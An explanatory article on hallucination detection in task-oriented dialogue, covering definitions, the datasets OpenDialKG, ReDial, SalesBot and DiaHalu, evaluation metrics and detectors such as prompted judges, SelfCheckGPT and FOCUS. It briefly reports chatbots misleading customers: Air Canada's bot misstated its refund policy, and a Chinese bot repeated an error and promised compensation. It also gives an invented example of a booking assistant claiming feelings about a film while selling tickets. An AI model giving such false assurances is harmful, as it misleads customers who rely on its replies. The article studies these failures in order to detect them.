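# Detecting hallucinated responses in task-oriented dialogue systems

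## Task-oriented dialogue systems and the detector's job

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with a person to help them complete a task, such as booking a table, changing a flight or choosing a film. Newer systems usually rely on a large language model, a neural network that writes text by predicting one word after another. Some of its replies are false or unsupported by anything the user or the company running the system supplied, yet they read as fluently as correct ones. Researchers call these replies hallucinations. In this field, the term covers replies that conflict with the earlier conversation, the company's records, a character the speaker should keep to, or the facts. Some studies also count irrelevant replies. A hallucination detector is a separate check, often another language model, that judges whether a reply contains such an error.

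In casual chat a made-up restaurant does little harm. In a booking system it can make the whole task fail, as Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini (2026), in *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs*, point out. ("TOD" is the usual abbreviation for task-oriented dialogue.)

### From a request to a reply

In *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, Zhang (2025) follows one restaurant request through the older kind of system, a pipeline of four modules. The user wants a moderately priced modern European restaurant in the south of town.

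1. The language understanding module works out what the user is asking for and fills in slots. A slot is a named attribute, such as area, food or price, that takes one of a set of values. Here "south of town" becomes area = south.
2. The state tracking module adds this to a running record of everything the user has asked for: price range = moderate, food = modern European, area = south. The system uses the record to query its database and finds one match, Restaurant Alimentum.
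3. The policy module picks the next action. With a single match, the sensible one is to recommend it.
4. The language generation module turns the action into a sentence: "How does restaurant Alimentum sound?"

If the user likes the suggestion, the same loop can run again to collect the day, time and number of guests. The system then writes a reservation to the database instead of reading from it.

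Zhang also puts the loop in symbols. At turn t, let s be the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, b the record of slots, c what the database returns, and r the reply. Then:

s → b

c = DB(b)

(s, b, c) → r

The middle line is an ordinary lookup, and the same query always returns the same entry. The two arrows are the places where a trained model has to guess. So a false statement can get in when the system works out what the user wants, or when it puts the answer into words. (It can also sit in the database from the start, if nobody has updated the opening hours.)

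The first kind of mistake is the typical one in a pipeline. If the understanding module mistakes "north" for "south", the user gets a recommendation for a real restaurant on the wrong side of town, even though every later module works correctly. *Spec-TOD*, a 2025 paper on building task-oriented dialogue systems with less data, lists this spread of errors from one module to the next among the pipeline's main weaknesses.

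 The remedy that *Spec-TOD* (2025) describes is to train all the components together.

A pipeline seldom invents a restaurant when its last module fills a fixed template with a name copied from the database. But building one requires developers to label many example conversations with intents and slot values, and *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) notes that this work is slow and specific to one domain.

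In the newer design, a single model generates the reply end to end. *Dialogue Systems Engineering* (2025) contrasts this architecture with the traditional pipeline. The model may still write out the slots and wait for a database result before it continues. In looser designs, a developer puts the relevant records in the model's prompt. Neither approach guarantees that the reply will match the record. In an example from Zhang, a user asks whether Café Milano is open now, and the system replies that it is open until 10 PM, when the real hours are 9 AM to 8 PM. Zhang's definition of hallucination includes cases like this, where the system has the relevant knowledge but still gets the answer wrong.

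Like the pipeline, the single model can mistake south for north. It can also produce a plausible reply, complete with a restaurant name, when the database query fails or never runs. In the pipeline, a template with no name to insert would usually fail in a way that somebody notices.

### When a customer relies on the reply

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death when Air Canada's website chatbot replied that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. The reply linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, found negligent misrepresentation, and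 ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model.

The error was in principle easy to catch, because the page that contradicted the reply was one click away. Lawyers still refer to the case. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) call it instructive for South Africa, though it does not bind the courts there.

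A more recent claim had the opposite outcome. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (October 2026) describes a student in China who received wrong information about a university campus from an AI chatbot. When the student corrected the chatbot, its output repeated the error and included a promise to pay RMB100,000 if the information was wrong. The student sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. It held that the promise did not bind the provider, since an AI is not a legal person. It also found no fault, because the provider had warned of the system's limits and had safeguards against hallucination, and the student had shown no actual harm.

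The two cases differ in law and in facts (Moffatt had paid for two flights), so the contrast between them supports only limited conclusions. But both decisions considered how much care the company had taken. Air Canada lost partly because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and the Chinese provider's safeguards counted in its favour. Companies therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to check replies.

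### Three collections of test conversations

Three public collections of conversations recur in research on detectors, namely OpenDialKG, ReDial and SalesBot. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses all three, drawing 1,000 samples from each as examples of good replies.

*OpenDialKG* (Moon, Shah and colleagues, 2019) contains 15,673 conversations, with 91,209 turns, between pairs of crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. One worker opened a conversation about a given film, book, athlete or singer. The other chose fitting facts from a list of related ones and wrote a reply around them. The facts came from a knowledge graph, a network of items joined by relations such as "wrote" or "has genre". The researchers built it by cutting the public database Freebase down to about 1.2 million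 facts. In the 12,320 conversations on films and books, the second worker acted as an assistant making recommendations. The rest are chit-chat about sports and music. Each conversation comes with the path its speakers followed through the graph, so a detector can compare a reply with the facts behind it.

ReDial covers only films. Li, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Conversational Recommendations*, also paired crowd workers, one looking for a film and the other recommending. Each pair had to mention at least four films and tag every title, and afterwards both workers recorded whether the seeker had seen and liked each one. The paper reports 10,006 conversations and 51,699 film mentions, and the ReDial website lists 11,348 conversations after the addition of a later test set. The release has no plot summaries or cast lists, and nothing in it can be used to check whether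 a reply names the right director.

Machines wrote much of the *SalesBot* collection. Chiu, Li and colleagues (2022) wanted conversations in which a salesperson chats with a customer, notices a possible interest and steers towards a sale. They had two copies of BlenderBot, an open-domain chatbot, talk to each other with different personas. After each turn, a question-answering model checked for any of six intents by answering questions such as whether the user was asking about finding movies. Once it answered yes, another model wrote a sentence to move from the chat to that topic. The task part then came either from an existing collection of task-oriented dialogues or from two more BlenderBots trained to play customer and salesperson.

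Crowd workers rated 3,916 of the conversations without knowing that machines had produced them, and their ratings were mostly a little above neutral. However, the paper's own sample conversation has flaws. When the customer talks about playing video games and asks "What about you?", the salesperson replies, "Yes, it is. I enjoy it a lot." Later the salesperson recommends films with placeholders where the titles should be. A follow-up paper, *Injecting Salesperson's Dialogue Strategies in Large Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), reports that a considerable amount of the SalesBot data does not fit its context. This is a problem for anyone who uses SalesBot as a source of good replies, because some of them are non-sequiturs.

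None of the three collections records real customers using a working booking system. Their conversations are closer to recommendation and small talk than to the restaurant example above, so results on them may not carry over to a system that takes reservations.

### What a detector takes in and gives back

The simplest detectors take the dialogue history (all turns before the reply) and the reply, and classify the reply as hallucinated or not. Xie and colleagues define the task this way. Some detectors also receive a knowledge base, which is the database, catalogue or graph that the reply must agree with. Detectors for chit-chat may receive a persona, a short description of the character that the speaker should keep to.

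A detector's inputs determine which errors it can find. Labruna and colleagues give an example in which the knowledge base lists two Spanish restaurants, Taberna and Espana, and one Lebanese restaurant, Beirut. A user asks for Spanish food, and the system replies that there are three Spanish restaurants. The detector needs the knowledge base to find this error. The user then asks for a cheap Spanish place, and the system offers Beirut, describing it as cheap and Lebanese. That description matches the knowledge base, so the detector needs the dialogue history to find that the user asked for a Spanish restaurant.

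Even with both inputs, a detector checks whether a reply agrees with them, not whether it is true. If the database has the wrong closing time, a reply that repeats it will pass.

A yes/no label is enough to hold back a reply or pass the customer to a human, but a detector can give more detail. Repairing the reply requires marking the span of text that is wrong, such as "10 PM" in the reply about Café Milano. Labruna and colleagues go further and look for the smallest set of changes that would make the conversation consistent. For a long conversation, a detector can instead identify the turn where the conversation first went wrong, which is mostly what a developer reviewing failed bookings will want.

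### Precision, recall and F1

In a hypothetical set of 100 replies, 20 are hallucinated. A detector flags 25 replies, of which 15 are hallucinated and 10 are not, so it misses 5 hallucinations.

Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are hallucinated: 15/25 = 0.60. Recall is the share of hallucinated replies that the detector flags: 15/20 = 0.75. F1 combines the two in a kind of average that stays close to the lower one:

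F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Accuracy would be 85% here, since the detector also passes 70 good replies correctly. That is only five points better than never flagging anything, which would get 80%. F1 gives a detector that never flags anything a score of zero, because it catches no hallucinations.

It has a trap of its own, at the opposite end. Consider a detector that flags every reply without reading it. Let p be the base rate, the share of replies that are hallucinated. Since the detector flags everything, a share p of its flags is correct, so its precision is p. It misses nothing, so its recall is 1. Therefore:

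F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

This is the always-flag baseline, and it rises quickly with the base rate. At the example's base rate of 20%, it is 0.33, well below the detector's 0.67. At a base rate of 50%, the baseline is also 0.67, so a detector with that score would do no better than flagging everything. The datasets that Xie and colleagues built each contain 1,000 good replies and 3,000 hallucinated ones. If a test set keeps that mix, p is 0.75 and flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.857.

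The base rate also matters in use. Suppose a company installs the detector from the example, and only 4% of its dialogue system's replies are hallucinated. The detector still catches three quarters of the hallucinations and wrongly flags one good reply in eight. Out of 1,000 replies, it catches 30 of the 40 bad ones and raises 120 false alarms on the other 960. Precision falls from 0.60 to 0.20 and F1 to about 0.32, so four out of five alarms that staff follow up will be false.

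## Which errors count as hallucinations

Counting a detector's false alarms requires first deciding which replies are free of hallucinations, and researchers have not agreed on that. In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) searched fourteen databases for definitions of the term and found no consistent use. However, most definitions rest on the same two distinctions, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

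### Agreement with the world and agreement with the source

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a reply factual if it agrees with the world and faithful if it agrees with the sources the system should be using, which in dialogue are the history and the knowledge base. They warn that other researchers use "factuality" to mean agreement with the source, which removes this distinction.

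A reply can be faithful to its source without being correct, and vice versa. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a model's input gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, but the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful. A reply that copies a wrong closing time from the database is faithful but incorrect.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, turn the two standards into formulas. Let R be the reference text and c a claim in the answer. R ⊨ c means that R gives enough evidence for c, R ⊭ c that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c that R contradicts c. Then an answer is:

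unfaithful if, for some claim c, R ⊭ c

factually wrong if, for some claim c, R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific and untrue

"Specific" here covers details such as names, dates and numbers. Both tests accept a correct answer with nothing added, and flag a wrong answer or a correct one with a false detail. Only the faithfulness test flags a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks.

A detector can score poorly because it applies a different definition of hallucination from the person grading it. Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions by the factual standard, then had seven language models judge the same answers. In most pairings of judge and answering model, changing the judge's prompt from the faithfulness standard to the factual one brought its labels closer to the human ones and reduced the share of its errors that were wrongly flagged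 answers. These were single questions with very short reference answers, so responses were especially likely to add true details that the reference lacked. The researchers add that faithfulness is often the right target when a task is tied to a given source. Answering from a restaurant's own records is close to that kind of task.

### Contradicting a source and adding to it

The other distinction is between intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, and extrinsic errors, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. Ji and colleagues give the example of a record that lists the Pickwick Hotel's price range as moderate. A reply that says the price range is high makes an intrinsic error. Saying the hotel is in San Diego is an extrinsic error, because the record has no location.

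The Pickwick may well be in San Diego. Ji and colleagues note that a true addition can make a text more informative, but that most researchers are wary of additions because nobody can check them against the source.

Checking a reply against a database also requires deciding whether to treat the database as complete. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue that anyone who uses the word should first state what is true for the purposes of the task, which part of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. They then classify each claim as true, false or unknown, and count a reply as a hallucination only if it contains a false claim. In one of their examples, a model working on a web page reports a Submit button that the page does not have. They stipulate that the page's code lists every button, so the claim is false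 rather than unknown.

The same stipulation suits a booking system. If the database lists every restaurant that the system can book, then a response that offers an unlisted restaurant counts as false, even if the restaurant exists. A claim that a listed restaurant has a pretty garden counts as unknown, because nobody expects the database to cover gardens.

"Extrinsic" also has a newer meaning. *The Map of Misbelief* and *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for language models, use it for errors measured against the model's training data. The older meaning is more useful for a booking system because the operator has the database but usually not the training data.

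### Five bad replies to one question

A made-up conversation shows how the errors differ. A user asks Pip, a cinema's booking assistant, for a film that ends before ten. Pip suggests *The Glass Orchard* at 7 PM. The user asks whether it is any good, and Pip answers that it is a computer program and has not seen the film. The user chooses the 7 PM showing and asks what two tickets cost with the Tuesday discount. In the knowledge base, tickets cost £9 and the entry for discounts is "none". A good reply would be: "Two tickets are £18. There's no Tuesday discount, I'm afraid."

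| Error | Definition | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | A person, place, product or other item with no basis in the history or knowledge base | "There's no Tuesday discount, but *Harbour Lights* at 7:30 is only £6." |
| Contradicted context | A conflict with something already said or on record | "There's no Tuesday discount. Two tickets for the 9 PM showing are £18." |
| Non-sequitur | A reply that does not follow from the conversation, whether or not it is true | "Tuesday is the day after Monday." |
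| Inconsistent persona | A conflict with the speaker's character description or earlier statements about itself | "There's no Tuesday discount, so that's £18. Worth it, though. I cried when I saw it." |
| Overreliance | Acceptance of a false premise in the user's message | "With the Tuesday discount, two tickets are £14." |

The categories overlap. The £14 reply is also an intrinsic error because it contradicts the knowledge base. The label "overreliance" identifies the source of the mistake, which matters for detection. A detector that compares the reply only with the dialogue history will find a Tuesday discount in the user's message and may fail to flag the reply.

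The remark about Monday fits neither distinction well. It is true, so it passes a factuality test. The cinema's database does not cover the order of the days, so a strict faithfulness test would flag it, but for the wrong reason.

Das, Saha and Srihari (2023), in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, divide invented names into those that resemble the right name and those that do not. They distinguish both from real entries in the wrong role, such as a film's director named as its star, and from errors that follow from a wrong name earlier in the conversation. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on OpenDialKG and had people check 800 of its replies. Invented names that resembled the right one were the most common error, appearing in 9% to 16% of replies depending on how the model chose its words, compared with 3% to 10% for those that did not.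 These rates are out of date, but the distinction is still useful because a plausible wrong film is harder to notice than an absurd one.

### The published lists

Xie and colleagues wrote three error patterns by hand for their synthetic data, and in a separate experiment had a language model propose five. They gave the model only good replies, so its patterns are guesses about possible errors rather than descriptions of observed ones.

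*DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a test set of 1,103 dialogues between language models, labelled with five types of error. Annotators and outside experts worked out together what each type covers. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (Zhang, Gangal and colleagues, 2024) creates training data by altering a system's replies. Its guide sorts the resulting errors into six types, including "none of the above".

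The table pairs up the error types in the lists. The matches are approximate, and a dash means that a list has no separate type for that error.

| Error | Xie and colleagues, by hand | Xie and colleagues, by machine | Chen and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or swapped entity | Entity inconsistency | False information | Non-factual | New entity |
| Wrong detail about a real entity | – | False information | Non-factual | Added attribute; changed relation |
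| Contradicted context | Entity inconsistency | Self-contradiction; poor handling of context and instructions | Incoherence | – |
| Inconsistent persona | – | Inconsistent persona | Incoherence | – |
| Non-sequitur | Irrelevant content | Incoherence and non-sequitur | Irrelevance | – |
| Reply with no useful content | Nonsensical response | Lack of pragmatic understanding | Incoherence | – |
| Overreliance on the user | – | – | Overreliance | – |
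| Faulty reasoning | – | Lack of common sense | Reasoning error | Inference error |
| Claim to knowledge or abilities that the system lacks | – | – | – | Overclaiming |

Definitions differ most over relevance. Chen and colleagues treat irrelevance as a separate type of hallucination, and their incoherence type includes what they call "factual and relevant nonsense". Zhang and colleagues told their annotators that the task did not test coherence or fluency. In a second dataset, they put vague replies in a separate "generic" class, which was neither faithful nor hallucinated.

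They also disagree about whether a true claim can be a hallucination. Suppose Pip had added, correctly, that the film's director once won an Oscar, but the knowledge base didn't mention it. Zhang and colleagues told annotators to mark such a reply as hallucinated even if they knew the claim was true. Chen and colleagues' non-factual type covers only false claims, so the remark about the Oscar would not count as non-factual.

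Only Chen and colleagues have an error type for overreliance. Their "reasoning error" type covers every mistake in their dialogues about maths problems, so it describes a setting more than a kind of error. Only Zhang and colleagues have a type for overclaiming, which includes promising an action that the system cannot take. This error is related to falsely claiming to have made a booking.

It is uncertain how well any of these lists fits real errors. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, play a chatbot on OpenDialKG and sorted the hallucinations it produced without being asked to. It added an attribute to a real entity in 54% of them and introduced a new entity in only 5%. Another 31% fitted none of the five named types. Xie and colleagues wrote only one pattern about facts by hand, a swapped entity, which therefore models one of the rarer errors in that sample.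 They wrote no pattern for the most common error, an added attribute.

Annotators find it hard to agree even on a yes/no label. Zhang and colleagues' annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.58. This score measures agreement between two people, corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues report 0.88 on a similar measure, but they calculated it after annotators had discussed and corrected labels that did not match, so it probably overstates how much agreement the definitions alone would produce.

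### A song title and three labels

Xie and colleagues illustrate their three hand-written patterns with one conversation from OpenDialKG. The speakers have been discussing the musician Calvin Harris and the song "Yeah 3x", and the user asks what "3x" means. In the good reply, the assistant says that Chris Brown sings the song, which came out in 2010, and that it is not sure what "3x" means.

The example of entity inconsistency is a reply that wrongly names LeBron James as the singer of a song. The pattern is defined as an entity that does not fit the dialogue history, but the history never names the singer and, if anything, suggests Calvin Harris. It supports Chris Brown no more than LeBron James, so a detector that sees only the history needs prior knowledge that a basketball player did not record the song. The example is therefore a factual error, and checking it requires a source outside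 the conversation.

Xie and colleagues' example of a nonsensical response is "Chris Brown sings it and it was released in 2010." This is their example of a good reply without its last five words, "not sure of the meaning". The shortened reply could be entirely true. The best defence of the label is that the reply is evasive, because the user does not learn whether the assistant knows the answer. But Xie and colleagues define a nonsensical response as one with no meaning or useful information in context, and this one gives as much information about the song as the good reply. It is hard to see how leaving out an admission of ignorance turns a true statement into a hallucination.

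The example of irrelevant content is "Yeah, 3x means three times or thrice in mathematics." This is the only one of the four replies that tries to answer the question, and it may be right if the song's title means "yeah" three times. It doesn't fit the pattern, which calls for a reply that is disconnected from the conversation, though mentioning mathematics arguably makes it a clumsy answer to a question about a song.

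Xie and colleagues put an example of each pattern into the prompt of the language model that generates the synthetic hallucinations, and they used the same three patterns for all three datasets. The nonsensical and irrelevant patterns account for 2,000 of the 3,000 hallucinated replies in each dataset. One example per pattern cannot show how many of those replies are evasive or off-topic without being false. But a detector could score well on them by learning to spot evasive or off-topic replies, without getting any better at spotting false ones.

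### Whether irrelevant and dull replies belong

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern may go beyond the conventional definition of hallucination to include any behaviour that a company wants to catch. They give the nonsensical pattern as an example.

Several papers define hallucination broadly. Ji and colleagues treat "nonsensical or unfaithful" text as the standard and most inclusive definition. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) counts violating the user's instructions as a failure of faithfulness. The taxonomy in *HAD* (2025) goes further and includes output of the wrong length or tone. A broad definition also makes practical sense, because a cinema customer who asks for a price is no better served by an irrelevant fact than by the wrong price. Chen and colleagues found that irrelevance and incoherence are widespread in task-oriented dialogue and chit-chat,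 so a detector that ignored them would miss much of what goes wrong there.

Liu and colleagues argue that "hallucination" should refer more narrowly to output that implies a false picture of the reference world. Output that gets the facts right but doesn't follow the instructions is a different kind of error and needs a different fix.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, are stricter in another way. They count only confident errors and exclude replies such as "I don't know", which at least warn the reader. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. They also found evidence that combining the two does harm. When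 they re-tested 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the detectors flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors. Such a detector can score well by catching the less harmful replies if the test labels both kinds as hallucinations.

The narrow side has the better argument about what "hallucination" should mean, but the broad side is right that a company needs to catch replies like the one about Monday. A database lookup can expose an invented film but not a true remark that doesn't answer the user, so a single score for both errors doesn't show which one a detector catches. Separate labels would fix this with little extra work. The case for including dull replies is the weakest, because "I'm not sure" is sometimes the best reply available, as it was in the conversation about "Yeah 3x".

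### Invention in small talk

Chit-chat also complicates the definition. Ji and colleagues accept some invention there because people want an engaging conversation, provided that it involves no severe factual problems. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), additions in open-ended dialogue may likewise be acceptable or even necessary if they fit general knowledge and introduce no false facts. Zhang and colleagues exempt only basic small talk, such as "I am fine".

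None of this settles the most common case, a chatbot's statements about itself. "I grew up by the sea" is false of any computer program, but it may fit the chatbot's persona. One workable rule is to accept such a statement the first time and count any later contradiction as an error, such as the same chatbot saying it has never seen the sea. Ji and colleagues class this kind of self-contradiction as an intrinsic error, with the chatbot's own earlier statements as the source.

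The argument for a stricter rule is that users may believe what they read. Even if Pip had never mentioned being a program, its claim to have cried at the film would be a personal recommendation from something that has never watched a film, made on behalf of the company selling the tickets. SalesBot's conversations raise this problem because they turn from small talk to selling. A detector for them would have to change its standard partway through, since "I enjoy it a lot" is harmless as small talk but becomes a sales claim once the selling starts.

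## Asking a language model to judge the reply

A prompted detector is a general language model given a conversation and instructions to look for errors in it. The model has no special training for this task, so a company that wants to stop counting dull replies as hallucinations only has to edit the instructions. Measuring the detector's accuracy is harder, because some models miss most errors, others flag almost every conversation, and the same model can do either depending on the test and the prompt.

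### From the prompt to a verdict

Chen and colleagues wrote a fairly typical prompt for DiaHalu, their set of test dialogues. It begins with a request to find errors in a conversation between speakers A and B, then specifies the type of conversation and whose turns to check. It then lists DiaHalu's five types of error. The model has to check each sentence against the conversation so far and output one digit, 1 for errors and 0 for none.

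The prompt also includes a hint that each dialogue has at least a 40% chance of containing an error; the true rate for the whole set is 43%. A company checking its own booking system would not know the error rate, and the hint should make the model more likely to flag errors.

A program then reads the digit. Two older open models, LLaMA-30B and Vicuna-33B, followed the format so poorly that Chen and colleagues had to add an example to the prompts. In *DialFork* (2026), newer open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 instead return the number of the first hallucinated turn, or "null" if they find none. The judges in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental-health chatbots, produce a score, and the researchers pick the cut-off that separates hallucinated replies from good ones. A score is more practical than a digit because staff can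 move the cut-off if they get too many false alarms.

Researchers often extend the basic prompt. They may add worked examples, which are conversations with the correct verdict attached. They may also have the model write out its reasoning before the verdict, a technique known as chain-of-thought. In Chen and colleagues' version, the model follows a checklist, comparing each reply with known facts and then checking its relevance, its consistency, its logic, and whether it responds to something false. Researchers may also supply retrieved evidence, such as search results or database entries. Without it, the judge can only use the conversation and what it learned in training, which won't include current details such as the price of a cinema ticket on a given day.

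It is hard to predict which addition will help. *HalluJudge* (2026) compares four prompting strategies with Gemini 3 and GPT 5.1, on comments about computer code rather than dialogue. The best was "tree of thought", in which the model explores several lines of reasoning before giving a verdict. It reached an F1 of 0.85 with Gemini 3 and 0.76 with GPT 5.1. Worked examples and ordinary multi-step reasoning did worst with both models, but even they reached 0.79 with Gemini 3, above GPT 5.1's best score, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of strategy.

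### Asking the same question twenty times

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is meant for cases where there is no database to consult. It is based on the idea that a model's answers will stay consistent across repeated attempts if it has learned a fact and vary if it hasn't.

Suppose that Pip, the cinema assistant, tells a customer that *The Glass Orchard* runs for 94 minutes. The detector puts the same question to Pip another 20 times, with the randomness turned up. If Pip has the running time in its prompt, nearly all the new answers should say 94. If it made the number up, they might say 102, 88 or 117. A language model then reads each new answer and says whether it supports the original sentence. Let x be 0 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 0.5 for anything else. With N new answers, the sentence's score is the average:

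S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

If 17 of the 20 answers fail to support the sentence and the other three support it, S is 0.85, which suggests a hallucination. Manakul and colleagues also compared the answers in four ways that take less compute. The best of these used a natural language inference model, a smaller network trained to classify whether one text contradicts another.

The SelfCheckGPT paper tested the method on 238 short biographies by GPT-3, in which people had labelled 1,908 sentences. The measure was precision averaged over all possible cut-offs. A random ranking scored 73, because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate, and the yes/no version of SelfCheckGPT scored 93. On the harder task of finding the worst sentences in biographies that were not entirely invented, it scored 53, against 30 for a random ranking. This score rose to 65 when sentences were compared with the opening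 paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article instead of the 20 new answers, so a company that has a reliable source should check replies against it.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Checking a biography of eight sentences requires 20 extra biographies and 160 yes/no judgements. Manakul and colleagues got nearly the same correlation with human ratings from four samples (0.76) as from twenty (0.78), so the method can be run with less computation.

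Dialogue creates two further difficulties because the method measures consistency rather than truth. If a customer mentions a Tuesday discount that doesn't exist, Pip may apply it in all 20 answers, and the false price will look reliable. If a customer asks for a suggestion, Pip may name a different film each time, and the original suggestion would look invented even if every film were showing that night.

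### Using the model's own probabilities

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability. Most of the probability goes to one word when the model has a clear answer, but it is spread over many words when the model is uncertain. FOCUS, a method from 2023, uses these probabilities to score each word without sampling extra replies. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula and retests the method.

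FOCUS ignores everything except keywords, such as names. A keyword's score is:

score = h + 0.9 × c

h = −log q + 2^H

Here q is the probability of the word in the reply, after a correction that gives more weight to rare words. A surprising word has a low q and so a high score. H is the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. If the model splits its probability evenly among eight film titles, H is 3 and 2^H is 8. If it gives one title all the probability, H is 0 and 2^H is 1.

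The last part, c, is an average of the scores of earlier words, weighted by the model's attention to each one when it produced the current word. If a film's title looks invented, the director's name also gets a higher score, even if the model gave that name a very high probability after that title.

Yeh and colleagues tested five such scores on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 short units, of which 15% were wrong. FOCUS did best, with a precision of 0.38, a recall of 0.66 and an F1 of 0.48. Flagging every unit would give an F1 of 0.26. Using the plain probability of each word gave an only slightly higher F1 of 0.29, because a rare word can be correct.

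Many commercial models do not expose their word probabilities, so a second, open model has to be used to calculate its own probabilities for the finished text. Manakul and colleagues found this a poor substitute. In detecting hallucinations in biographies written by GPT-3, GPT-3's average word probabilities scored 83, while those of the open model LLaMA scored only 75, close to the 73 expected from random guessing.

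### How DiaHalu came about

Researchers can use DiaHalu to compare all these methods on whole conversations. Its 1,103 dialogues cover general knowledge, task-oriented dialogue, chit-chat and maths problems. For the task-oriented part, Chen and colleagues took topics from two existing collections, one about everyday services and the other about bus routes, and had GPT-4 suggest more. Two copies of GPT-3.5 or two copies of GPT-4 then talked to each other for six to ten rounds, with one copy playing the customer. The researchers rewrote any customer turns that did not sound human, had the models continue from there, and labelled only the other copy's replies.

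Each annotator first labelled about 50 dialogues of each kind. They discussed their disagreements with outside experts in online meetings and agreed on what each label covered. They then labelled the rest, voted wherever they differed, and had the experts check the results. For each dialogue, they recorded whether it contained a hallucination, where it was, what type it was and why. The agreement score of 0.88 was measured at the end of this process.

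The annotators found hallucinations in 75 of the 210 task-oriented dialogues (36%) and 99 of the 263 chit-chat dialogues (38%). The rates were higher for general knowledge (46%) and maths (50%). Many of the hallucinations in the general-knowledge dialogues were false facts, while incoherence, irrelevance and overreliance were common in task-oriented dialogue and chit-chat. These percentages don't show how often hallucinations occur naturally, because the researchers started with about 4,000 dialogues and removed near-duplicates, partly to balance good and hallucinated ones.

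Chen and colleagues present these errors as natural because nobody asked the models to make mistakes, but their instructions came close to doing so. The model playing the service provider received a topic but no database. It had to give specific numbers and use its imagination, and it could make up reasons for refusing a request. In chit-chat, the instructions to both speakers suggested quick changes of topic, so some of the irrelevant replies may have come from following those instructions.

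Some labels are also doubtful. In the sample dialogue that the paper prints in full, an early reply describes Pluto as a dwarf planet in the Kuiper Belt that was once counted as the solar system's ninth planet. A later reply correctly confirms that Pluto is in the solar system. The annotators marked the later reply as a hallucination because it "contradicts" the earlier one, but the two replies are consistent. They did not mark a reply that gives the average distance between Neptune and Pluto as 4.5 billion kilometres, which is Neptune's distance from the Sun. The dialogue's overall label, hallucinated, is still right because of the wrong distance. But the recorded type is incoherence, so a detector that correctly classified the distance as a false fact would be scored as wrong on a test of error types. One sample is weak evidence about the other 1,102 dialogues.

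Chen and colleagues also found that errors tend to follow errors, which they call snowballing. For each round after the first in the hallucinated dialogues, they counted new errors after an earlier error, error-free rounds after an earlier error, and first errors. New errors after earlier ones were the most common, and their share grew as the conversation went on. Part of that growth is automatic, because more of the dialogues already contain an error with each round. Stronger evidence is that rounds after an earlier error more often contained a new error than not. But the same pattern would appear if the model handled a topic badly throughout, without the first error causing the rest.

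Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still often make errors in long conversations. On the deliberately hard questions in *HalluHard* (2026), which cover law, research, medicine and coding, the average hallucination rate was 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

### The scores, and a detector that flags everything

The table gives results on DiaHalu as percentages. They come from Chen and colleagues' 2024 paper, except for the Gemini 2.5 Flash row and the always-flag baseline. Vukovic, Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026), using only the task-oriented part of DiaHalu. The baseline is calculated from the counts of hallucinated dialogues.

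| Detector | Task-oriented: precision | Recall | F1 | Chit-chat: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33 | 3 | 5 | 56 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 74 | 31 | 43 | 68 | 21 | 32 |
| GPT-4, written-out reasoning | 73 | 40 | 52 | 81 | 29 | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60 | 36 | 45 | 70 | 38 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one worked example | 61 | 37 | 46 | 71 | 39 | 51 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference model | 39 | 63 | 48 | 45 | 47 | 46 |
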